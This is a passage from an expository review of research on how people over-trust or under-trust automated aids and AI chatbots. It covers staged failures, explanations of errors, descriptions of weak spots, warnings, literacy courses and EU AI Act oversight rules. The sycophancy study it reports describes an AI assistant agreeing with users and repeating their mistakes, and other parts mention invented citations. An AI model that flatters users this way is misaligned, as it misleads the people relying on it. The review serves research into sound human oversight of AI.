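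Lopez and colleagues take the single-voice result as a sign of system-wide trust, since a fault in one room changed opinions of the others. But those opinions improved, so distrust did not spread. The students may have noticed how well the other rooms worked by comparison, or learned over 48 further rounds that those lights were reliable, as the researchers also suggest. The number of voices had no significant effect on how much students used the automation in each room, so the difference in their reported opinions did not clearly extend to their behavior.

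### Failure as a vaccine

A recent proposal for teaching people about AI depends on the kind of carry-over that the Berlin students did not show. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) argues that learners should meet AI failures in manageable doses, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened pathogen. Learners start out impressed, then experience a failure that has consequences for them, such as an invented citation or praise for bad work. Finally, they learn when to accept an answer, when to verify it and when to ask an expert. Komissarov holds that instruction alone cannot replace the unpleasant middle stage.

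The idea comes from research on persuasion. In 1961 William McGuire proposed that people resist attacks on their beliefs better if they have already met weakened counterarguments and practised answering them. Komissarov cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which Banas and Rains pooled the results of earlier studies and found that this works in many contexts. They also found that people became more resistant even to counterarguments the treatment had not covered, an effect called "umbrella protection". More recently, researchers ran 90-second videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube ads, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

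If AI failures worked in the same way, a student who had once fallen for an invented citation would also be harder to fool with a wrong calculation or a flattering review, and trainers would not need to stage each kind of failure.

In persuasion research, however, even new counterarguments attack the same belief, and the person knows what that belief is. An AI's mistake need not contradict anything the user believes, and it often looks like a good answer. To catch it, the user has to know what to check, and that depends on the mistake. Looking up a case catches an invented citation but not a wrong sum. Komissarov acknowledges the related problem that classical inoculation protects an attitude people already hold, while his course tries to build a new ability.

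He says the proposal is untested for AI. His evidence comes from an online programming course with 57 students, no control group and no validated measure of how well students' trust matched the AI's reliability. He describes two of the students. One let an AI design the structure of an entire application, which then produced wrong results during a live demonstration. Afterwards the student still accepted AI code for individual functions but took charge of the overall design and wrote tests. The other student's analysis was lavishly praised by the AI, but a classmate immediately found a basic error in it. From then on, that student routinely asked the AI what was wrong with a piece of work before asking for its approval.

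Komissarov finds these stories consistent with umbrella protection because the students developed different strategies. But each strategy dealt with the failure the student had just experienced, and neither story includes a test with another kind. The first story seems similar to the Berlin result, in that the student trusted the part that failed less but kept trusting the rest. Komissarov himself says a proper trial would have to measure, among other things, carry-over between types of AI distortion. Until someone runs one, the closest evidence is the missed-alarm experiment, in which students experienced two real failures and gained no visible protection against a third failure of a different kind. That experiment was small and used a fault-finder with fixed functions, so it casts doubt on umbrella protection for chatbots without ruling it out.

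### A failure for each function

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail. For AFIRA, this means at least missed alarms and false diagnoses, and probably false alarms. If there is time to cover only one kind of failure, the case for false diagnoses is strongest, because they cause more errors than missing advice does and practice with missed alarms seems to do nothing to prevent those errors. If an aid's missed alarms are far more dangerous than its wrong advice, missed alarms should come first.

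Showing trainees every kind of failure takes time if practice must also reflect how reliable the aid is. To show two failures of each kind while keeping both functions about 95% reliable, the trainer needs about 40 faults. At the Berlin pace of ten faults an hour, that takes four hours for only two functions. Telling trainees the true failure rates would allow a shorter session, provided they believe those figures over what they have just seen.

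The list is harder to draw up for language models because they have no fixed set of functions. A lawyer might use the same chatbot to find precedents, summarise a contract and calculate interest. A practice memo with invented citations may well teach law students to check that a case exists. The Berlin results give little reason to expect them also to read a real case to see whether it supports the argument, so the memo should include some real cases that don't support the argument.

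## Explaining why the aid errs

Trainers have time to stage only a limited number of failures, but an explanation takes a few sentences and can cover failures that the trainee never encounters. It might give the cause of the errors, the conditions in which they occur, or their rate. For example, a lawyer who uses a chatbot might hear that it invents cases because it generates plausible text instead of looking cases up (a cause), that most of the invented cases are attributed to minor local courts (a condition), or that one citation in twenty is false (a rate). The lawyer could learn from any of these that the chatbot is fallible, but they differ greatly in how much they help the lawyer judge a particular citation.

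### One aid explained by cause, condition and rate

In their 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues describe what they told students about the program that helped them look for camouflaged soldiers. The program quickly scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If the contrasts indicated that a soldier was probably there, it displayed the word "present" and a red circle. Otherwise, it displayed the word "absent" and a green circle.

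In an invented example, the program is wrong on 20 of 200 slides, including 16 of the 40 with strong shadows and 4 of the other 160. A student working alone is right 80% of the time on both kinds of slide. Should the student believe the program when it reports a soldier on a slide with strong shadows?

A student who knows only the rate should accept the program's answer, because the program is right 90% of the time and the student 80%. But the same reasoning applies to every other slide, so the student ends up with 180 correct answers and catches none of the program's errors.

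A student who knows the condition can do better. On slides with strong shadows the program is right only 24 times in 40, or 60%, so the student should judge those slides themselves and accept the program's answer on the rest. That gives 32 correct answers on the shadowy slides and 156 on the others, 188 in all.

A student who knows only the cause knows that the program looks for contrasts and that things other than soldiers can produce them. With some thought, the student might guess that shadows are the problem and so work out the condition, but rocks are an equally reasonable guess. If the student overrules the program on 40 rocky slides without strong shadows, where it is right 39 times, the total falls to 173, seven fewer than the student would get by accepting everything.

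A condition lets the user apply the earlier rule for when a check is worth making with a different p for each type of case, rather than the single p that a rate provides. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a model based on a similar idea, in which trust is the perceived probability that a system will be right in a given situation.

Knowing the condition under which an aid errs helps only if the user can recognise it in the case at hand and does better than the aid when it applies. If strong shadows also confuse students, so that they are right on only 55% of those slides, going by their own eyes gives a total of 178, slightly worse than accepting every answer. Limited time can also make the condition hard to recognise. The slides in the soldier task stayed on the screen for about three-quarters of a second, so a student who had missed the shadow could not look again.

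### Explained errors and unwarranted trust

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) used this task in three studies of how an aid's reliability affects trust and how trust affects reliance. The participants were students at Cameron University, and the slides showed terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post.

In the 2001 report, about half of the slides contained a soldier, some easy to see and some not, and the instructions described missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there as equally serious. In an experiment where students saw the program's answer first, they erred on 27% of the slides that the program got wrong and 13% of those it got right. A good explanation of why the program errs would lower the first rate without raising the second.

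In the 2003 studies, the students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, as the perfect automation schema predicts.

Students who learned why the aid might err did not react this way. The explanation made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

This result is awkward for anyone hoping to correct the belief that machines do not err. Explaining why the aid errs reassured students about it. The reassurance was useful when the aid was reliable, because it kept them from rejecting good advice, but it encouraged them to follow bad advice when the aid was poor. For example, someone who is right 80% of the time alone gains ten percentage points by following an aid that is right 90% of the time, and loses twenty by following one that is right 60% of the time.

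Users cannot judge how reliable an aid is from an explanation of why it errs. Two programs may both look for human-like contrasts, and one may be much worse at it, yet the same explanation is true of both. The errors that students had seen were better evidence of their aid's reliability, but the explanation seems to have led them to give that evidence less weight.

The explanation may have this effect because it makes errors seem limited to certain conditions. A student who hears that some feature of the terrain can cause the program to err may conclude that the program is reliable whenever that feature is absent. The explanation may also make an error seem excusable. People forgive a colleague more easily for misreading a smudged label than a clear one, and they may likewise forgive a program that mistook a bush for a soldier. The explanation may also have prepared students for errors, so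 that the errors surprised them less. Something similar may have happened with the drone teams whose trust in their pilot held steady after they heard that it was still in development.

Dzindolet and colleagues found that both trust and reliance rose, which fits all of these accounts. An experiment could distinguish between them. If students think the explained errors are confined to slides with the troublesome feature, they should rely on the aid less on those slides and more on the others, which would be close to discrimination. If they merely find the errors excusable, they should rely on it more on both. Experimenters could also give some students an irrelevant explanation, such as a remark about the age of the camera, to see whether any reason has the same effect.

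The result also raises a doubt about combining explanations with staged failures. In the Berlin experiments, students who had seen the fault-finder fail checked it more. A trainer might naturally explain such a failure afterwards, but an explanation that makes it look excusable could undo some of this benefit. The soldier studies don't justify concluding that it would, because people spotting a soldier at a glance could do little except accept the aid's answer or prefer their own, whereas the Berlin students could open readings and find out who was right. An explanation might increase trust and still show an operator which readings to open.

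If the aim is only to stop people from abandoning a good aid, telling them how often it errs is safer than explaining why, because an error rate encourages reliance only when the aid performs well. In an experiment mentioned in the 2001 report, students saw how the program's performance compared with their own, either after each slide or at the end. This feedback reduced disuse of a program that outperformed them, but it would not have encouraged students to rely on one that performed worse than they did.

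### Telling users where the aid fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) test conditions much more directly in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They use "behavior description" to mean a short statement of how an AI performs on a particular group of cases. They point out that developers often know where a model performs poorly but cannot simply fix it, because retraining the model to fix one problem may create others. In the meantime, users could at least know where the problems are.

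They recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each of them classify 30 items. Some judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and others sorted satellite images or bird photographs into ten categories. Within each task, a third of the people worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the AI's answers plus, for items in a weak group, a description.

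The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that everyone saw the same number of errors. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one weak group, and one of five in another. For the hotel reviews, the weak groups were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For the images, they were easily confused pairs, such as meadows and golf courses, or red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. A typical description was that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item, or that it confused two categories 80% of the time.

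Everyone who had the AI heard that it was 90% accurate overall, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items, or 73%. The people without descriptions knew only the overstated rate, while the others also knew the conditions under which it did not hold.

The descriptions worked best on the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers identified these birds less accurately than people working alone, so relying on the AI had led them to miss answers they could have got right. People who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those with the AI alone. A condition is supposed to produce this result by helping users recognise a doubtful case, set the advice aside and use their own skill to find the right answer.

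In the other five weak groups, the descriptions made no significant difference. Each person saw only five items from each group, so the experiment could have missed modest effects, but Cabrera and colleagues also give reasons to expect none. People who sorted satellite images without help were already right about 90% of the time, so they had little to gain from it. The researchers suggest that people in the review task may not have known whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

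That is a little surprising, because a review can only be genuine or fake. If the AI is right on 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right on 80% of them. Someone who reversed the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepted it everywhere else would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Yet average accuracy on the review task stayed below the AI's 73% in every condition. Perhaps people did not think to reverse the AI's answers, or did not trust the stated figure enough to try. Telling them "For reviews like this one, choose the opposite of the AI's answer" might have helped more than giving an accuracy figure.

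On the reviews and the birds, people given both the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate overall than people working alone. But they were not significantly more accurate on any task than people given only the AI. Cabrera and colleagues' main result, that descriptions can make people and AI more accurate together, therefore rests on a comparison that doesn't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the AI. The woodpecker results are the only clear evidence that the descriptions themselves helped people reject wrong answers.

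People seemed to need practice to use the descriptions. Among those who saw them, accuracy on the reviews rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each item, or some 18 points over the session. On the birds, it rose half as fast. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that people may need to read even a useful condition more than once before they absorb it.

### What users conclude from silence

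Cabrera and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people seemed to rely more on the AI for items that had no description. This was sensible in the experiment, because the AI was right on 95% of those items.

The evidence for this effect is thin. On ordinary reviews, the AI alone raised accuracy over unaided work by somewhere between 3 and 24 percentage points, and the AI with descriptions raised it by somewhere between 10 and 31, so the ranges overlap heavily. On ordinary bird photographs, the two groups with the AI did not differ significantly.

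If the effect is real, though, it could cause trouble outside the laboratory. When descriptions appear beside doubtful cases, users may assume that an unmarked case is safe, much as they would if an alarm stayed silent. The experimenters knew about every weak spot because they had created them, but developers of a real system know only the ones they have found. If a hospital marks blurred scans because its AI is known to be weak on them, its radiologists could become less careful with sharp scans that show a rare disease, even though the AI also fails there and nobody has noticed yet. An accurate description of one weakness would then have led them into the bounded-error mistake.

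The descriptions did not change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how likely they were to use it again. In the soldier studies, an explanation had raised trust, but the difference may mean little because the tasks, the aids and the questions about trust all differed. Still, people learned to overrule the AI about woodpeckers without reporting less trust in it, so a trainer who measured only trust would have missed the one clear benefit.

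The experiment also showed each description on the screen next to the item it applied to, so participants did not have to remember the weak groups or recognise them. An employee who learned in a training course that the AI does badly on reviews of fewer than 50 words would have to remember this days later and notice that a review was short. Cabrera and colleagues mention that designers might show descriptions only during training or the first few uses, but they did not test this. Their result is therefore better evidence for labelling doubtful cases as they appear than for teaching people about them beforehand.

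One participant who had seen only the AI's answers commented afterwards that it was good at the main class of bird but might get the subclass wrong, which is roughly what the participant would have learned from the descriptions. People who look for a pattern can therefore learn when an aid tends to fail by seeing its failures, provided that the pattern is simple and they can tell when the aid has failed.

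Looking for the pattern can also backfire. *To Err Is AI!* (He, 2024) tested whether critically evaluating an AI system's performance in a debugging exercise would help people estimate the system better and rely on it more appropriately. Instead, they relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early. The students in the soldier studies relied on their aid more after an explanation, but the problem may be the same, since neither group became clearly better at telling good advice from bad.

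### Language models and their weak spots

For chatbots, the case for telling people when the aid is likely to fail still rests mostly on argument. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with a chatbot's plausible but false answers. It concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that more specific information about where an AI tends to fail looks promising but has little evidence behind it.

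Much of that promise comes from the experiment with the reviews, satellite images and birds. Blanchard and colleagues say it showed better error verification and more appropriate reliance across all three tasks, but this overstates the result, because five of the six weak groups showed no significant improvement. Cabrera and colleagues also measured how accurately people answered, which is only indirect evidence of whether they had checked anything. They timed each answer, but the times were too erratic to use.

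Numbers, citations, medical guidance and the terms of a company's policy may be riskier than the rest of a chatbot's output. But Blanchard and colleagues point out that none of the studies they review compared a risky kind of content with a safer one in the same experiment. So those studies cannot show whether a customer who knows that an airline's chatbot is unreliable about refunds will check the refund rules and still accept its answers about baggage. A test would need both kinds of question, with some false answers to each.

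An explanation can also be specific without describing a group of cases. When researchers matched the wording of a language model's explanations to its internal confidence, the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy narrowed. In effect, the wording gives users an estimate of how likely the answer on the screen is to be right, so they do not have to recognise the conditions under which the model errs. This works only to the extent that the model's confidence predicts whether it is right.

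People also use "explanation" to mean a justification of a single answer, which is different from an explanation of why an aid errs. A chatbot that gives three reasons for a medical answer explains why that answer should be right, but not why or when it gets medical questions wrong. The reasons also may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested justifications of this kind with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions using a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it included links to sources. Supporting details made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers by less than the details did, and reduced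 reliance on incorrect answers.

An explanation increased unwarranted reliance both in the first of these findings and in the soldier studies. But the students in the soldier studies learned why their aid might be wrong, while Theta's users read reasons to think it was right, so one result does not replicate the other. The finding about links fits the rule for when to check, because a link lowers C, the effort of looking something up, whatever the user believes about the machine.

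People could recognise one warning sign in Theta's answers for themselves, because some of the supporting details contradicted each other. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when this happened. A trainer could easily tell users to be suspicious when an answer contradicts itself. However, only three of the 12 explanations that came with wrong answers had such contradictions, so a user who took consistency as a sign of truth would have accepted the other nine.

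A description of when an aid fails can also go out of date. Cabrera and colleagues note that an updated model may start to fail where users have learned to trust it, and they recommend updating the descriptions along with the model. For example, a lawyer who has learned that a chatbot invents cases from minor courts will need a new description if the next version gets those cases right but starts misquoting famous ones.

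## Warnings and courses about the limits of AI

Most people who use an AI system at work will never practise on staged failures or read a description of its weak spots. They are more likely to see a notice that the system can make mistakes, or to take a course on how such systems work and where they go wrong. Notices and courses can reach thousands of people because nobody has to build a simulator or find out exactly where the system fails.

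Aviation researchers tested this kind of instruction long before chatbots. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, and taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and having a second crew member reduced neither.

One possible reason for the split is that a wrong instruction on a screen gives people something to suspect. When the automation misses a problem, nothing on the screen reminds them of what they learned, so they have to keep checking unprompted. The Berlin students who had experienced missed alarms did learn to watch the quiet periods more closely, but hearing about the danger may not be enough to teach people to do this.

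In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a similar test with professional aircrews. Neither training about automation bias nor displayed prompts to verify the automation's output had an effect. So trainers cannot count on the earlier reduction in commission errors, especially with people who already have their own habits in the cockpit.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A longer course might work better. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

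Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received them with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

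Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the damage because they include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians who received errors put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors (the average of 90.5% and 61.7% is 76.1%). That figure would be higher if noticing an error made them doubt the sound advice too.

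The trial therefore shows that physicians can still be misled by AI after taking a substantial course on it. It does not show whether the course helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it. If the same errors would have lowered physicians' scores by 30 points without the course, then the course prevented about half of the harm, but if they would have lowered scores by 14 points, it had no effect. To find out, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each given either sound or flawed recommendations. A later trial of case-by-case cues does not answer this question, because it also enrolled only physicians with AI training.

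Qazi and colleagues also did not measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Their comparison shows how much worse physicians did when they received wrong advice, but not how often they rejected sound recommendations or how they would have done without ChatGPT.

### A short lesson and what it did to good advice

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) included an untaught group, though the lesson was only a text. The participants were 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen read an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what its limitations are and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. On average, the full text took 4.3 minutes to read and the introduction took 0.9.

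The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. For each puzzle, the pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's solution, and if they declined, they chose from four other answers.

Puppart and Aru measured acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, so they found a problem that many other studies would have missed. Pupils who had read the lesson rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% for the others, a statistically significant difference. They also accepted fewer of the wrong solutions, 48.7% compared with 55.9%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

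The untaught pupils accepted right solutions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the gap was 14.5 points for those who had read the lesson. This gap is a rough measure of how well pupils could tell right solutions from wrong ones. The pupils who had read the lesson had become more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at telling when it was wrong.

The paper's title is more definite than its evidence. With so few pupils, the margin of error on the acceptance of wrong solutions is about 20 points either way, so the lesson could have reduced that acceptance considerably. Puppart and Aru doubt that pupils rejected more good advice because the lesson had given them a general aversion to ChatGPT, since an aversion should also have reduced acceptance of wrong solutions. But that acceptance was seven points lower among the taught pupils, and the true reduction may have been as large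 as the one for right solutions, so a general loss of trust remains a plausible explanation.

Pupils who read the lesson reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that the pupils may already have known about these. If so, the lesson may have achieved so little because it tried to correct a belief that many of them did not hold.

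The pupils also had trouble finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong solution. They chose it 22 times out of 69, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. In the rule for when a check is worth making, d was very low. Telling these pupils that ChatGPT makes mistakes could lower their estimate of p, but it could not teach them to solve the puzzle.

Some earlier texts seem to have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment in which Chiang and Yin reduced people's over-reliance on an AI by telling them that it performs worse on data unlike anything it has seen before. That text named a condition under which the AI fails, so it was closer to a description of a weak spot than to a bare warning. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

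Surveys had also suggested that literacy lessons might help. In one that Puppart and Aru describe, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation than clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with it. But people who have learned a lot about machine learning probably differ from other people in many ways, so a lesson may not make everyone else behave the same way.

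A short lesson may at least influence which questions people bring to a chatbot. In an online experiment with about 600 people, those who had seen brief material about ChatGPT said they were less likely than a control group to use it for riskier health questions. Their intention to use it for lower-risk questions did not change. A trainer would hope for this selective caution, but the result concerns what people said they would do, and the experimenters did not test whether they could recognise a wrong answer.

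### Workshops, lectures and practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why people should not accept a fluent answer uncritically. The pupils discussed common problems in such answers and then practised in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

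Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of these faulty prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When pupils who had attended accepted a faulty prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

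The groups accepted good prompts at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%), so the workshop seems to have made pupils suspicious mainly of faulty prompts. However, the effect on faulty prompts was not significantly larger than the effect on good ones, and the groups did not differ significantly in an overall measure of how well pupils told the two apart.

Accepting a prompt is also different from accepting advice. Clerc and colleagues measured separately how pupils treated good and bad prompts, and asked whether they thought the chatbot's answers were correct, but did not count how often pupils adopted right and wrong answers. Neither the workshop nor the test included checking facts against outside sources. The groups may have differed from the start, because which classes attended the workshop depended on the school timetable. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

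One result does suggest that practice in the workshop helped pupils write a usable replacement for a prompt they rejected. Among pupils who had not attended, those who rejected a good prompt and wrote their own tended to end up with worse answers. This was not the case among pupils who had attended. By contrast, the Estonian pupils who rejected ChatGPT's solution mostly had nothing better to replace it with.

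Some errors are particularly hard to teach about because they begin with the user. One example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied it with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked a list of items for each of four imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. People who began with worse rankings received worse advice, partly because the assistant repeated their mistakes.

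Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people received general tips on writing prompts, while 32 learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. In the second group, the assistant became less likely to rank a user's wrong items in the same places as the user had. But it did not repeat fewer of those items overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

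Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the comparison tests the extra strategies, not the warning. Koyuturk and colleagues measured the quality of the advice and of the final rankings, but did not separate acceptance of right advice from acceptance of wrong advice. Their training changed what people asked for, which is different from making them more sceptical of the answer.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

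Students whose rankings had improved or got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Counting the students who improved and those who got worse is more informative than reporting only the average, which rose, but these counts don't measure how often students accepted right and wrong advice. There was apparently no group that skipped the lecture, so nobody knows whether more than 26 students would have got worse without it.

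Hayden and colleagues recommend following such a case with a teacher-led discussion. This would make the exercise similar to the failure experience in the Berlin experiments, because students would find out when the chatbot had misled them.

### Disclaimers beside the answer

A disclaimer at least appears when the user needs it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 people online and gave each two difficult reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, all advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack information about the user's situation.

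Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and measured responses to good and bad advice separately. On the law-school questions, people without the reminder switched to right advice 66% of the time and to wrong advice 56% of the time. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 44%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a simple measure of discrimination, where 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. The reminder raised it from 1.17 to 1.62.

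This is a good result for a sentence that is easy to add, and unlike the Estonian lesson, the reminder did not make people reject more good advice. People who saw the reminder also gained less confidence when they switched to a wrong answer than when they switched to a right one, so some may have sensed which advice was doubtful.

However, the result is fragile. On the jar task, the reminder did not significantly help people distinguish good estimates from bad ones. They completely adopted bad estimates less often (21% instead of 32%), but they also completely adopted good estimates somewhat less often (39% instead of 47%), although the second change could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also tested two other interventions on both tasks, which makes six comparisons. If none of the interventions had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look as convincing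 as the law-school result about a fifth of the time. The reminder also did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers to the law-school questions.

Other tests of general warnings are less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis, and some saw its standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not change how they responded to its advice. Blanchard and colleagues also review an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which measures meant to draw attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

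A stronger instruction may not help. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, summarises a 2025 study by two of its psychologists, Peters and Scharlau. Participants sorted geometric shapes into categories, or decided whether images were real or AI-generated, with advice from an AI that became less accurate as the experiment went on. The researchers explicitly told some participants to question every piece of advice. This instruction hardly changed how those participants used the advice, and their performance tended to get worse.

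The same participants did notice when the AI began to make more mistakes, and they trusted it less as a result. Within this study, then, people responded to the AI's errors but barely to an instruction to expect them. This agrees with the Berlin experiments, but the comparison is less controlled here because Peters and Scharlau assigned only some participants to receive the instruction, while all of them saw the errors.

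Organisations have a reason to display warnings even if users ignore them, because a warning might limit the organisation's liability. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that warnings give organisations much protection. They cite a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

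### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The version adopted in 2024, before the amendments of 2026, requires providers to supply such a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations and disregard or override its output. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

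Article 4, in the same 2024 version, covers AI systems more generally. It requires the companies that provide or use them to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The measures should take account of what staff already know and the context in which they will use the system. An organisation checking its present duties needs the amended text for the correct wording and dates.

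As worded in 2024, neither article sets a test of whether staff can catch a wrong recommendation. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course that many employers would probably consider sufficient, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. To check whether its own course works, an employer could give staff cases that include some wrong recommendations, before and after the course, and count how many wrong recommendations they accept and how many right ones they reject. A second group that takes the course later would show whether any improvement came from the course or from seeing the test twice.

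## How long the correction lasts

A trainee who has just seen an aid fail will probably be careful with it that afternoon. The next failure may come months later, after hundreds of correct answers, and by then the lesson may have faded. The trainee may trust the aid again, check it less thoroughly, or fail to notice when it is wrong, and any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose a pharmacist's software misses a dangerous drug interaction, and she starts looking up every prescription herself. A year later, she may say she trusts the software again but still look everything up out of habit. One day she may be distracted while looking something up and misread the entry. A researcher who asked about her trust would conclude that the correction had worn off, while one who counted her searches would conclude that it had lasted, and neither would have predicted the misreading.

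### Twenty correct diagnoses after a failure

The Berlin experiment, in which half of the 88 students experienced one early failure, measured trust as well as checking and errors. Reichenbach and colleagues split each half into two groups of 22. One group worked with the fault-finder AFIRA for half an hour and received five correct diagnoses before the final false one. The other worked with it for two hours and received 20 correct diagnoses first. All the students expected to work for two and a half hours, so they could not guess which fault would be the last.

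Students in the two-hour groups rated AFIRA's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and again at the end. Among those who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first three blocks. When AFIRA then failed, their trust dropped sharply, to slightly below its starting level.

Trust fell immediately among those who experienced the early failure, and it was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

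Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for one failure. The figure is rough because it comes from a single group, and the last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses. But trust clearly recovered, which fits the one-week process-control experiment, where differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test session.

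Checking did not follow the same pattern as trust. Students who had experienced the early failure checked slightly more throughout than those who had not (97.4% of the needed readings compared with 92.0%), and neither group's checking changed significantly over the two hours. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment cannot show that an early failure prevents checking from declining, because the students who had seen no failure also kept checking at a steady rate. The researchers had told everyone to check every diagnosis, and both groups came so close to doing so that there was little room for a difference.

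The errors at the final false diagnosis are harder to interpret than the totals suggest:

| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The overall difference, nine errors against two, comes almost entirely from the half-hour groups, where the split was six against none. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. After 20 correct diagnoses the split was three against two, which is no evidence of a benefit, so the protection may have faded within two hours.

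The correction may also have lasted. With 22 people per group, the difference between groups after 20 diagnoses has a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points, and the contrast between the short and long sessions could be due to chance. The evidence on whether one failure still prevents errors after 20 correct answers consists of only five errors.

This is the second experiment in Manzey and colleagues, with the same 65 men and 23 women, the same €70 payment and the same number of errors in every group. They acknowledge that effects like these usually develop over months and years in real work, whereas researchers have to produce them within a few hours in the laboratory.

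### Readings opened but not taken in

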